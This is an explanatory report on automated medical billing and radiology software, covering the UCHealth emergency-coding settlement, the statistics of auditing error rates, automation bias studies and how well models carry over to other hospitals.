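Denial rates also change when payers change how they screen claims. MDaudit (2026), which sells auditing software to hospitals, reports that coding-related denials rose by as much as 26% in a year and complains that payers automatically flag and deny valid claims. The company profits from hospitals' worry about denials, but a payer's new screening software could easily cause such a rise without any change in hospitals' coding. If the payer in the example began to catch 40% of overcharges, Tool B's denial rate would rise to 1.39%, although its codes would be no worse.

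A random audit is a better measure because it includes claims that nobody suspects. Every year, Medicare reviewers check a stratified random sample of the claims it pays directly against the coverage, coding and payment rules, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. For fiscal year 2025, an estimated 6.55% of these payments were improper; for hospital inpatient stays, the rate was 3.15%. These aren't coding error rates either. In most of the improper payments across CMS's programmes, reviewers had too little documentation to decide whether the payment was right, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026).

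### UCHealth's automatic rule for emergency visits

In November 2024 UCHealth, a health system based in Aurora, Colorado, agreed to pay $23 million to settle allegations that it had overcharged Medicare and TRICARE, the health programme for military families, for emergency visits. The coding system at issue used a fixed rule rather than machine learning.

The code in dispute was 99285, the highest of five levels for an emergency visit. On a hospital's claim, which is separate from the physician's, the level should reflect the resources the hospital used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, the billing system assigned 99285 when the number of times staff had checked a patient's vital signs exceeded the number of hours the patient had spent in the department, except for visits shorter than 60 minutes.

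Suppose a woman with a sprained wrist spends two and a half hours in the department. A nurse checks her vital signs when she arrives, after she takes a painkiller and before she goes home. That is more than one check an hour, so under this rule the hospital would bill her visit at the same level as a heart attack.

A payer would have had trouble spotting this on any single claim, because the code was valid and the claim wouldn't show how often a nurse had taken the patient's blood pressure. The pattern across claims was much easier to see, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, CMS reports consistently identified UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for its use of 99285. UCHealth's coders complained about the rule many times. Patients also complained, and UCHealth responded to them individually but left the rule in place.

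The allegations cover claims from 1 November 2017 to 31 March 2021. Timothy Sanders sued in April 2021 under the whistleblower provisions of the False Claims Act, which let a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Sanders received $3.91 million. He was a certified coding specialist who worked at UCHealth, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024).

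UCHealth did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations. It told CBS News that it denied them and had settled to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit (CBS News' *UCHealth settles federal fraud case for $23M*). It also refused to sign an agreement that would have let the health department's inspector general oversee its compliance, so the inspector general reserved the right to exclude UCHealth from federal health programmes over the alleged conduct (HHS-OIG's *University of Colorado Health d.b.a. UCHealth*).

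If the allegations are right, the coders and CMS had both seen the problem but UCHealth kept the rule, so better error detection would not have helped much. The case is still a warning for hospitals that automate coding, because the people who complained, and the one who sued, were coders who saw the bills. Software that sends charts straight to billing leaves fewer people to notice problems and object.

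A trained classifier could make such an error harder to find. Anyone at UCHealth who read the rule could have questioned it. But a model trained on UCHealth's old bills might learn to associate frequent vital-sign checks with code 99285, and could keep applying that pattern after UCHealth deleted the rule.

### Who is responsible for an automated claim

According to National Law Review, a provider remains responsible for a claim coded by software, as for a note drafted by an AI scribe, and may have to repay the money even if the mistake was innocent. The heavier penalties of the False Claims Act apply only if the provider acted knowingly, which under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Restitution made up $11.5 million, or half, of UCHealth's $23 million settlement.

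The government relied on the coders' complaints and the reports from CMS to argue knowledge. Arnold & Porter observe that outlier data could be evidence that a hospital knew its codes were inflated. A hospital that monitors its software and ignores the results may therefore create evidence against itself, but one that never checked an unsupervised system could also be accused of reckless disregard. Arnold & Porter recommend regularly auditing automated tools, analysing billing trends and responding promptly to employees' complaints.

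The hospital is the obvious target because it submits the claim and receives the payment. A software vendor could also be liable, since the Act covers anyone who causes another party to submit a false claim.

### What a clean audit can rule out

Hospitals often audit automated coding by having an expert recode a random sample of charts. The 3/n limit that applies to tests of ChestLink applies to these audits too, and it follows from a short calculation. If the software gets a share p of charts wrong, the chance that n random charts contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

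p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Charts checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors that could remain in 100,000 bills |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If an auditor checks 300 charts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the auditor finds one error, that upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

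The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites an estimate that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors when they double-check reports. If auditors catch 90% of errors, the bound rises slightly, from 3/n to 3.3/n. But an auditor who has only the chart can't detect some errors at all. The invented diabetes in the earlier example is in the signed note, so a coding auditor would approve the diabetes code every time, however large the sample. The hospital would need a recording of the visit or the patient's account to find the error.

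When software reports scans as normal without a radiologist, rechecking a small sample will usually miss rare errors. Suppose a hospital's software clears 4,000 chest X-rays a year and misses a clinically significant abnormality in about one in 650 of them, the rate in the UK audit of ChestLink. That is about six a year. If radiologists reread a random 10% of the cleared X-rays, they have a 53% chance of seeing none of the six, and the hospital could easily conclude that its software had made no serious mistakes.

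Radiologists may also reread cleared scans less carefully than they read ordinary ones. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss disease more often when it is rarer among the scans they read. Almost every cleared scan is normal, so a radiologist who rereads hundreds of them will expect to find nothing. A hospital could counter this by mixing in scans with known abnormalities and counting how many the radiologist finds.

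### Why software repeats its mistakes

The 3/n bound treats each chart as a separate test, which is more reasonable for a team of coders than for a program. A tired coder may pick the wrong code while others get the same kind of chart right, but a program that misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it wherever it occurs.

Suppose a hospital's 10,000 charts fall into 100 types of 100 charts each. If people get 1% of charts wrong at random, they will nearly always make between 70 and 130 errors. If software instead has a 1% chance of getting every chart of a given type wrong, the expected total is still 100 errors, but the chance of no errors is 37% and the chance of 200 or more is 26%.

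Auditors have to allow for this. If a sample of 300 charts contains ten from each of 30 types, and the software treats all charts of a type alike, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests. The upper bound on the error rate is then nearly 10%, not 1%. It would be better to check a few charts of every type, including the rare ones, than many charts of the common types.

Repeated software errors are easier to trace than a coder's random slips, because finding one slip gives little help in finding the next. Once an auditor finds a software error, the hospital can search for every chart with the same pattern, correct the bills and fix the cause. UCHealth could presumably have found every affected visit with one database query.

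### When radiologists trust the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. A human check adds much less safety if this bias means the reviewer tends to miss whatever the software missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

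*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment in radiology, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. But no real AI was involved, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust.

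In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the English breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, to read the same ones with a commercial product made by Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations on these images with AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47, which suggests a less thorough search.

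The newest study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026), gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees chose the right next step much less often when the estimate was wrong, but senior trainees' accuracy hardly changed.

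| Readers | Measure | AI right or absent | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | Correct rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | Correct rating | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | Correct rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Taib: screening readers | Cancers found | 71% | 39% |
| Dusunceli Atman: junior trainees | Correct next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: senior trainees | Correct next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

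Experience seems to help, but the table doesn't support relying on it. The senior trainees had the findings written out for them, so they only had to notice that the AI's estimate didn't fit. The screening readers had to find the cancer in the image first, and despite having far more experience than the trainees, they missed many more cancers with the software than without it.

False alarms mislead experienced readers less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. A false mark gives readers something specific to examine and reject, which they don't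 have when the software misses a cancer.

The screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues even did better with AI on healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. Their specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because some marks came with low suspicion scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

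Other work suggests that radiologists can be more sceptical of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings made by either AI or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether AI or a radiologist had made the first reading (19.1% compared with 13.6%). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, but the study also found that final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader, a result that goes against the company's interests.

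Most of that extra correction involved false alarms. Across all first readings in the study, human and AI, the second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A second reader therefore helps catch missed disease but can't be relied on to do so.

Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded people's interpretations of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. A July 2025 study that RSNA (2025) publicized found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support.

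The software's net effect on readers' sensitivity depends on how often it misses disease. Suppose it misses 15% of cancers and lowers readers' sensitivity on those by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. Overall sensitivity then falls by 4.8 points, and the software has to raise sensitivity on the other 85% of cancers by nearly 6 points to make up for it. The 32-point loss comes from 14 selected cancers. It may be smaller in ordinary screening, where readers see AI errors much less often, or larger, since readers who rarely see the software fail may come to trust it more.

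Triage tools may influence radiologists less than software that marks a suspected cancer, because a radiologist knows that an unflagged scan is only lower in the queue. But none of the experiments covered here tested that directly. Until one does, hospitals shouldn't assume that a radiologist who later reads the scan will catch what the tool missed as reliably as one reading without AI.

### Checking again when scanners, patients or codes change

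Software that passed its first audit can later get worse, even if no one changes it. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns that radiologists used to a good system may not notice a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on separate cases representative of its own patients, in an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

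Running a new version of the software on a stored set of old scans is enough to check the update, because any difference in the results must come from the software. This test can't detect a problem with a new scanner, since the old images came from the old machine. To find such a problem, radiologists need to read a sample of the new scanner's images without seeing the AI's results.

When patients are sicker, a larger share of the X-rays the software clears are abnormal, even if the software performs as before. A clinic that starts accepting sicker patients should therefore audit their X-rays separately and not rely on its earlier results.

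Coding changes are easier to prepare for because they are published in a list. At first, a hospital can send human coders every chart that might need one of the 418 new, deleted or revised CPT codes. It can then release each group to the software once a sample has no errors. Changes in a payer's rules need the same treatment.

Simple counts can give an early warning between audits. A hospital can track, by site and month, the share of charts the software finishes, scans it flags or clears, and visits billed at each level. A sudden rise in billing code 99285 would stand out, although the count can't show whether patients were sicker. An error present from the start would not appear as a change, so the hospital also needs to compare itself with others, as CMS did with UCHealth.

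In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line every time they disagree with the AI. After a year, he argues, the log would show where the tool fails in that department. This takes little effort and should work well for triage, where a radiologist reads every scan, but it can't be used for scans or charts that the software finishes alone, because there is no human result to compare.

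Small regular audits are also slow to detect a gradual decline. Suppose a coding tool's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and an auditor checks 100 charts a month. To keep false alarms to about 2% of months, the hospital investigates only if the auditor finds four or more errors. It would notice the doubling in about 14% of months, so it would typically take about five months to react. If the auditor checked 1,000 charts a month and the hospital investigated at 18 or more errors, it would notice in about 70% of months. Few hospitals will want to recode 1,000 charts every month, but they could do it for a month or two after a major change and return to smaller samples if the results are good.

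## Why these tasks were automated first: checkable answers and other explanations

Hospitals let software bill for X-rays without review years before any vendor offered the same for inpatient stays, and clinicians still have to sign every note that an AI scribe drafts. One explanation is that hospitals hand over a task when they can check the software's answers against known correct ones and can tolerate its mistakes. If so, the fact that software works alone on such a task doesn't show that it has general medical competence, the ability to deal with whatever problem a patient brings.

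### The claim and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Where software acts alone, an answer key exists that marks its output cheaply and consistently.
2. In those tasks, someone is likely to notice an error and reverse it before it does much harm.
3. Hospitals let the software act alone because of these two features, and not mainly for other reasons such as a shortage of staff.
4. Software can do such a task well enough without general medical competence.

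All four are empirical, though the last also depends on what counts as general competence. The step from the premises to the conclusion is a matter of probability. Suppose a doctor thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being generally competent. Suppose also that hospitals would let 90% of competent systems code X-rays alone, and 60% of narrow ones. When the doctor learns that a hospital lets this system do it, the chance rises only to

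0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

For a task that hospitals would give to only 5% of narrow systems, the same news would raise the chance to 82%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the choice of task matters so much.

### Three kinds of answer key

The fastest way to check a code is against a written rule. A program can check instantly, and at almost no cost, whether a code still exists or fits the patient's age. But most coding rules need a person to apply them, which can take a coder up to an hour for an inpatient stay. The rule can't be wrong about what is billable, because it defines that, but two coders may apply it differently.

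An answer key based on expert agreement takes as long to produce as the experts need to read the case. It is expensive because several experts have to read each case, as in the Danish test of ChestLink. The key is wrong whenever they all miss the same tumour.

The patient's later outcome is the slowest of the three ways to check an answer. In LungIMPACT, lung cancers that followed a normal result from both the software and the report were typically found about six months later. Even this check can be wrong, since a cancer found after six months may have been invisible on the first image, and a patient who moves away may never be counted. But it can reveal disease that everyone missed at the time, which the other two checks can't do.

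### How often human coders agree

Studies of agreement often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Coders and auditors agree fairly well on emergency records. Peng, Eastwood and colleagues, in *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, compared hospital coders with auditors on 1,636 records from 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. They chose the same main diagnosis code on 82.2% of records, with a kappa of 0.82. At individual hospitals, agreement ranged from 57.9% to 93.4%. Differences in auditing may explain some of that range. One coding coordinator audited all the Calgary records, where agreement was 91.1%, while elsewhere students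 did the first audit and experienced coordinators checked it.

Many of the disagreements were minor, such as the choice between two codes for chest pain, but in 16.5% of them the coder and the auditor had recorded completely different conditions. They disagreed even about pneumonia with no identified organism, the diagnosis of the man with the cough. Hospital coders used that group of codes on 20 records, and the auditors agreed on only 15.

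Coders agree less when they have to list every relevant diagnosis. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, compared how two teams coded the same 110 outpatient notes from a public research collection. On average, 73% of the codes given to a note came from both teams. Two clinical coders then reviewed each code and judged 89.8% of one team's codes and 86.4% of the other's to be defensible. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77%, so most of the gap came from choices that the rules allow. On one note the teams had no code in common, and an auditor found all four codes defensible.

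This result also helps interpret vendors' claims of 95% accuracy. An auditor who asks whether each code is defensible will report higher accuracy than one who recodes the chart without seeing the original codes and counts matches. If a vendor doesn't say which method it used, its figure could come from either one.

Visit levels have been a weak point. PsychiatryOnline describes a survey by Mitchell King and colleagues, published in 2002, in which 136 certified coders chose billing levels for six hypothetical office visits and agreed on the level 58.7% of the time. The survey shows that trained people can disagree widely even when they have a written rule. It is a poor guide to agreement today, because fewer than half of the 300 coders approached replied and the rules have since changed. ACEP's *2023 Emergency Department Evaluation and Management Guidelines* explains the newer rules for emergency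 visits.

Agreement is worse on hospital wards. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) had two outside physicians code each of 100 French intensive-care records and compared their codes with the treating physician's. All three chose the same main diagnosis for 34% of patients, and only 18% of codes appeared on all three lists. The doctors had a few hours' training in coding, so professional coders would probably do better. But in *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a senior coder who recoded 464 cases from a Malaysian teaching hospital disagreed with the original coder's main diagnosis in 49.8% of them. For secondary diagnoses, which can move a stay into a higher payment tier, kappa was only 0.108.

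Short, simple text is much easier to code consistently. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* reports a kappa of at least 0.81 for 69 of 105 codes, and 0.97 for ordinary high blood pressure. The studies use methods too different for an exact ranking, but coders generally agree more on the kinds of record that hospitals automated first.

Hospitals can also make the answer key more consistent. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, two coders learning ICD-11, the newer international code set, had reached an agreement (kappa) of only 0.50 on the main condition after 40 charts. After more training, discussion and expert advice, they passed 0.8. The premise that coding has a consistent answer key is therefore partly true, and hospitals can make it truer by settling on conventions.

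### How often radiologists agree

The comparisons in the imaging studies are less direct, because they mostly set a routine report against a later review. In the Danish test, the hospitals' reports had missed 6.5% of the X-rays that the expert panel considered critical. In the Finnish test, the original radiologists had reported an abnormality on 164 of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared, and two reviewers dismissed all but nine of those reports. The reviewers often accepted that the finding was there but didn't think it mattered, so radiologists can agree on what an image shows and still disagree about whether to call it normal.

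Readers also disagree about the image itself. In the English experiment on automation bias, readers without AI split six to four over one normal mammogram. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary mammograms is surely higher. Such disagreement is one reason Oxipit automates only plainly normal X-rays.

### When the code matches the note but not the patient

Coders can agree that a code matches the note without establishing whether the patient had the condition. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which diagnosis codes identified only 7.5% of patients with low blood sodium and 15% of those with high potassium, though patients without these conditions almost never received the codes. Two coders could agree on every one of these charts and still miss more than nine in ten of the patients with low sodium.

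How well hospital codes match the charts depends on the diagnosis. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* compared Canadian hospital codes with a separate review of the charts. Agreement was perfect (kappa 1) for HIV in some groups of hospitals and coders, but no better than chance (kappa 0) for blood-loss anaemia in smaller hospitals. Both conditions were rare in the sample, which makes kappa unstable, but the difference is plausible because a blood test can settle whether someone has HIV, while coding blood-loss anaemia requires a judgement about how much loss is too much, which insurers and hospitals dispute.

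A coding program can score perfectly against the written rules and still be wrong about many patients. The rules are the right standard for billing, but not for research or for a doctor who relies on the diagnosis list.

### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer proposed a way to tell when experience leads to good judgement. Their 2015 paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, separates the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) uses this idea to argue that engineers should build kind systems.

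Radiology coding is kind by this definition, except for the yearly changes to CPT. The software learns from old coded reports and then codes new reports that follow the same templates. Clinical notes are less kind, because an old note doesn't show what its author left out.

When a hospital removes the human reviewer, it also loses part of the evidence that justified doing so. While software for reporting normal X-rays is being tested, a radiologist also reports every X-ray, so the hospital can see each mistake. Once the software works alone, radiologists no longer report the X-rays it clears, and its worst errors are all among these. Coding has a milder form of the same problem. After launch, much of the feedback comes from payers' denials, and a vendor that retrained its model on denials would teach it to avoid overcharges and ignore undercharges.

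The theory is an imperfect fit because it describes people who learn from their own cases. A coder may change her habits after an auditor corrects her, but a program usually stays the same until its maker retrains it. The kindness of the environment therefore matters mainly for the maker's training data and the hospital's audits.

### What ease of checking explains

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and it ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Proposing a new diet has almost none of these properties, since it could take years to find out whether the diet helps people.

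Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing the answers in advance. Hospitals had unintentionally done this for coding, since decades of billing left them with millions of coded charts. A computer can instantly compare a model's codes with the old ones and give partial credit. But the studies of human coders show that they don't always agree on the right codes, and the old codes contain mistakes.

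Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested something close to Wei's argument. They trained two small open language models on hospital discharge summaries, first by having them imitate coded examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the better ones. The reward was the F1 score, which counts both wrong and missing codes against the model. On the full set of codes in MIMIC-IV, the larger model's F1 score was at best 0.03 before training. It rose to 0.52 after imitation and 0.59 after reinforcement learning, almost level with the specialized classifier PLM-ICD, at 0.60.

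The result supports Wei's argument, because a model that was useless at coding became competitive on a task whose answers a computer can check. But most of the gain came from imitation, which needs an answer key but not the trial and error of reinforcement learning. An F1 score of 0.59 is also far too low for billing without review, and the codes in the answer key came from a single Boston hospital.

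Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument by Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, who adds that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts. This is possible in medical coding, where a model can code the same old chart repeatedly, but not in treatment, where clinicians can't return a patient to the same starting point.

Wei's argument is about what AI can learn to do, which is different from what it is allowed to do alone. He notes that some answers take as long to check as to produce. This is often true of billing codes and X-ray readings, because an auditor has to read the chart and a radiologist has to look at the scan. If each new case were quick to check, hospitals could check them all and would have little reason to remove the reviewer. The answer key matters mostly before launch, when a hospital tests the software on a sample of cases to decide whether it is good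 enough.

### The four systems compared

| | Billing codes | AI scribes | Imaging triage | Normal X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Written rules, as coders apply them | The conversation, and clinicians' views of what belongs in a note | The radiologist's report on the same scan | Expert agreement, then the patient's later health |
| Delay of feedback | Until an audit or a denial, if there is one | Minutes, if the clinician notices while editing | Until a radiologist reads the scan | Often months for missed disease |
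| Reversibility | Usually high: the hospital corrects the bill | High before signing, lower once others rely on the note | The order is reversible, lost time is not | The report is reversible, lost time is not |
| Remaining oversight | Audits of samples | A clinician signs every note | A radiologist reads every scan | Rereading of samples, if the hospital does it |
| Degree of autonomy | Full for many outpatient charts | None, if the clinician reads the draft | Over the reading order only | Full by design, but rare in practice |

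Three of the columns fit the claim well. In triage, a radiologist reads every scan, which provides an answer to check the software against, and hospitals let the software reorder the reading list. When software clears an X-ray that shows disease, the error comes to light slowly and the harm may be irreversible, and very few hospitals have removed the radiologist from this task. Clinical notes have no agreed correct version to check against, and the clinician still signs them.

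The premise that errors are tolerable only partly fits billing codes. Hospitals can reverse a wrong bill, but they have to notice it first, and a payer may pay it without question. At UCHealth, the alleged overcharging went on for more than three years. The premise also leaves open who has to tolerate the errors. A hospital decides whether to let the software bill on its own, but the payer, and sometimes the patient, bears the cost of an overcharge, so the hospital may tolerate some errors mainly because someone else pays for them.

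### Other explanations

High volume matters because vendors build products for work that hospitals do thousands of times a week. It also provides training data and lets vendors test each new kind of chart quickly. But volume can't explain which tasks come to run without a human reviewer. Almost every visit produces a note, so scribes have at least as much volume as radiology coding, and chest X-rays are plentiful too.

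Staff shortages help explain why hospitals want autonomous coding software, but they are a weaker explanation for where it works alone. TechTarget cites a national shortage of medical coders of up to 30% and a federal estimate of about 14,200 openings a year through 2033. If shortages determined what was automated first, hospitals would have started with the jobs that are hardest to fill. At UC Davis Health, those jobs require the skills to code complex cases at a large academic hospital, but the hospital started with entry-level radiology coding.

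A stronger alternative explanation is that little money is at stake in each case. If a coder's work on a case costs s and an average error costs L, unreviewed software saves money only while its error rate exceeds the coder's by less than s/L. Suppose a coder costs $40 an hour. An X-ray that takes two minutes to code costs $1.33, and if an error costs $20, the software's error rate can be up to 6.7 percentage points higher than the coder's before the saving disappears. An inpatient stay that takes an hour to code costs $40. If an error costs $40,000, the figure that UC Davis's coding chief gave for one diagnosis, the allowable difference is 0.1 points. Most inpatient errors cost much less, but even at $4,000 the difference can be only 1 point.

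This calculation could explain why radiology came first without relying on checkable answers. But the two explanations are connected, because a hospital has to measure how much worse the software is than its coders to use the rule. It can't reliably measure a difference of 0.1% if coders disagree with each other on a large share of inpatient diagnoses.

Regulation is the best rival explanation for the gap between billing and imaging. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act excludes billing software from the definition of a medical device, while triage software needs FDA clearance. British hospitals can't let software sign off X-rays, however accurate it is. But the same law covers radiology bills and inpatient bills, so it can't explain why hospitals automated one type years before the other. Device rules also partly reflect the concern about irreversible errors, since the EU classifies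 diagnostic software by the worst harm a wrong decision could cause.

None of these other explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Checkable answers and tolerable errors are plausibly the main reason some kinds of coding were automated before others. It is less certain that they are the main reason for the difference between coding and imaging, because the law alone could explain much of it.

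### Whether coding software relies on general medical knowledge

The claim that these tasks need no general competence is hardest to defend for language models. A model trained on a vast range of text may assign medical codes accurately because it understands medicine. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) takes this view, arguing that accurate coding demands deep clinical reasoning as well as fluent language.

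Shing and colleagues at Amazon provide some evidence for it. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, without special training, using a simple instruction to code each note. On inpatient summaries it scored 0.49, about the same as PLM-ICD, which had been trained on such records. On four sets of outpatient notes, it beat PLM-ICD by 16 to 18 points. Two of those sets were private, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. A classifier trained on outpatient notes might have closed the gap, but the general model handled the switch from inpatient to outpatient notes without that training.

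General models also have an advantage with unusual cases. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that follows the official guidelines step by step, and reports the best results so far on rare diagnosis codes. Some of the researchers work for the vendor Corti. The paper also reports that trained classifiers still do better on frequent codes, which make up most of what hospitals send to billing without review.

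Other results suggest that medical knowledge is only part of what a coder needs. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give their language model explicit relations between codes because they found that such models don't capture complex coding rules by themselves. In the Amazon study, a short description of each team's habits, such as whether to code every condition mentioned, raised the general model's score on the 110 shared notes from under 0.5 to between 0.66 and 0.70. The description added no medical knowledge, only information about what those coders would write down.

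Using medical knowledge to infer a diagnosis can even lower the score, because a coder may not bill a diagnosis based on a test result alone. When Shing and colleagues told the model to code as broadly as possible, including by inferring conditions from test results and medication, its scores fell by 10 to 21 points on every set of notes. The instruction changed the model's coding in other ways too, so inference may have caused only part of the fall.

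The counter-case weakens the fourth premise. Some coding products probably use broad medical knowledge, and they may need it for long or unusual charts. But hospitals were already letting rule-based software and trained classifiers bill without human review, so permission to code an X-ray is weak evidence that a system has that knowledge. Unreviewed inpatient coding of the kind AKASA has announced would be stronger evidence if outside auditors confirmed its accuracy, because a narrow system is much less likely to manage it. Even then, the software would be working from conclusions that doctors had already written down.

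## How far the results carry over to other hospitals and harder tasks

People draw three conclusions from the early deployments, and each needs different evidence. Hospitals mostly buy this software based on results from elsewhere, so they have to infer that it will work as well on their own patients. The two bolder conclusions are that software that handles simple cases can also handle hard ones, and that software that codes bills or clears X-rays could also diagnose and treat.

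| Inference | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| To another site | A chest X-ray model moves to a new chain of clinics | A test on the new site's own cases, with enough diseased patients to measure sensitivity |
| To a harder version of the task | Coding software moves from outpatient visits to inpatient stays | A separate score on the hard cases, including those the software used to pass to a person |
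| To a different task | A model that answers medical questions starts renewing prescriptions | A test of the whole new task, then a trial that follows what happens to patients |

### From one hospital to another

In a well-known 2018 study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

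Pneumonia was far more common at one of the training hospitals, which may explain part of the drop. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A program that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from, and rated every Mount Sinai image as suspicious, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set without looking for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that their models could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but this was no help in detecting pneumonia on the Indiana X-rays.

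In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American maker of hospital record systems, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at the University of Michigan's hospital was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

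SimonMed's recent results suggest that such local training can make a large difference. The chain tested a model that writes chest X-ray reports and had learned from more than 5 million X-rays and their reports. On X-rays from 143 SimonMed centres, the model found 62.6% of lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer. After SimonMed trained it further on more than 150,000 of the chain's own outpatient X-rays, it found 80.8%.

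After tuning on local images, the model missed 19.2% of nodules, down from 37.4%. But detection improved more for nodules than for any other finding, and SimonMed reports a "modest" loss of specificity without giving a figure. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a nodule. The tuned model would find about 36 more of them. If its specificity fell by three points, it would also raise 294 more false alarms, about eight for each extra nodule. Lowering the model's threshold would also find more nodules and raise more false alarms, without any new training. To show how much the model had learned from local images, SimonMed would have to compare the original and tuned versions at equal specificity.

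These results come from a conference poster, announced in November 2026, that SimonMed's chief medical officer is presenting. The announcement doesn't name the model. It may be the Lunit model that, according to AuntMinnie, SimonMed had agreed to tune on its own images and reports. If so, the model was tuned and tested on images from the same chain, and another chain would have to test it again.

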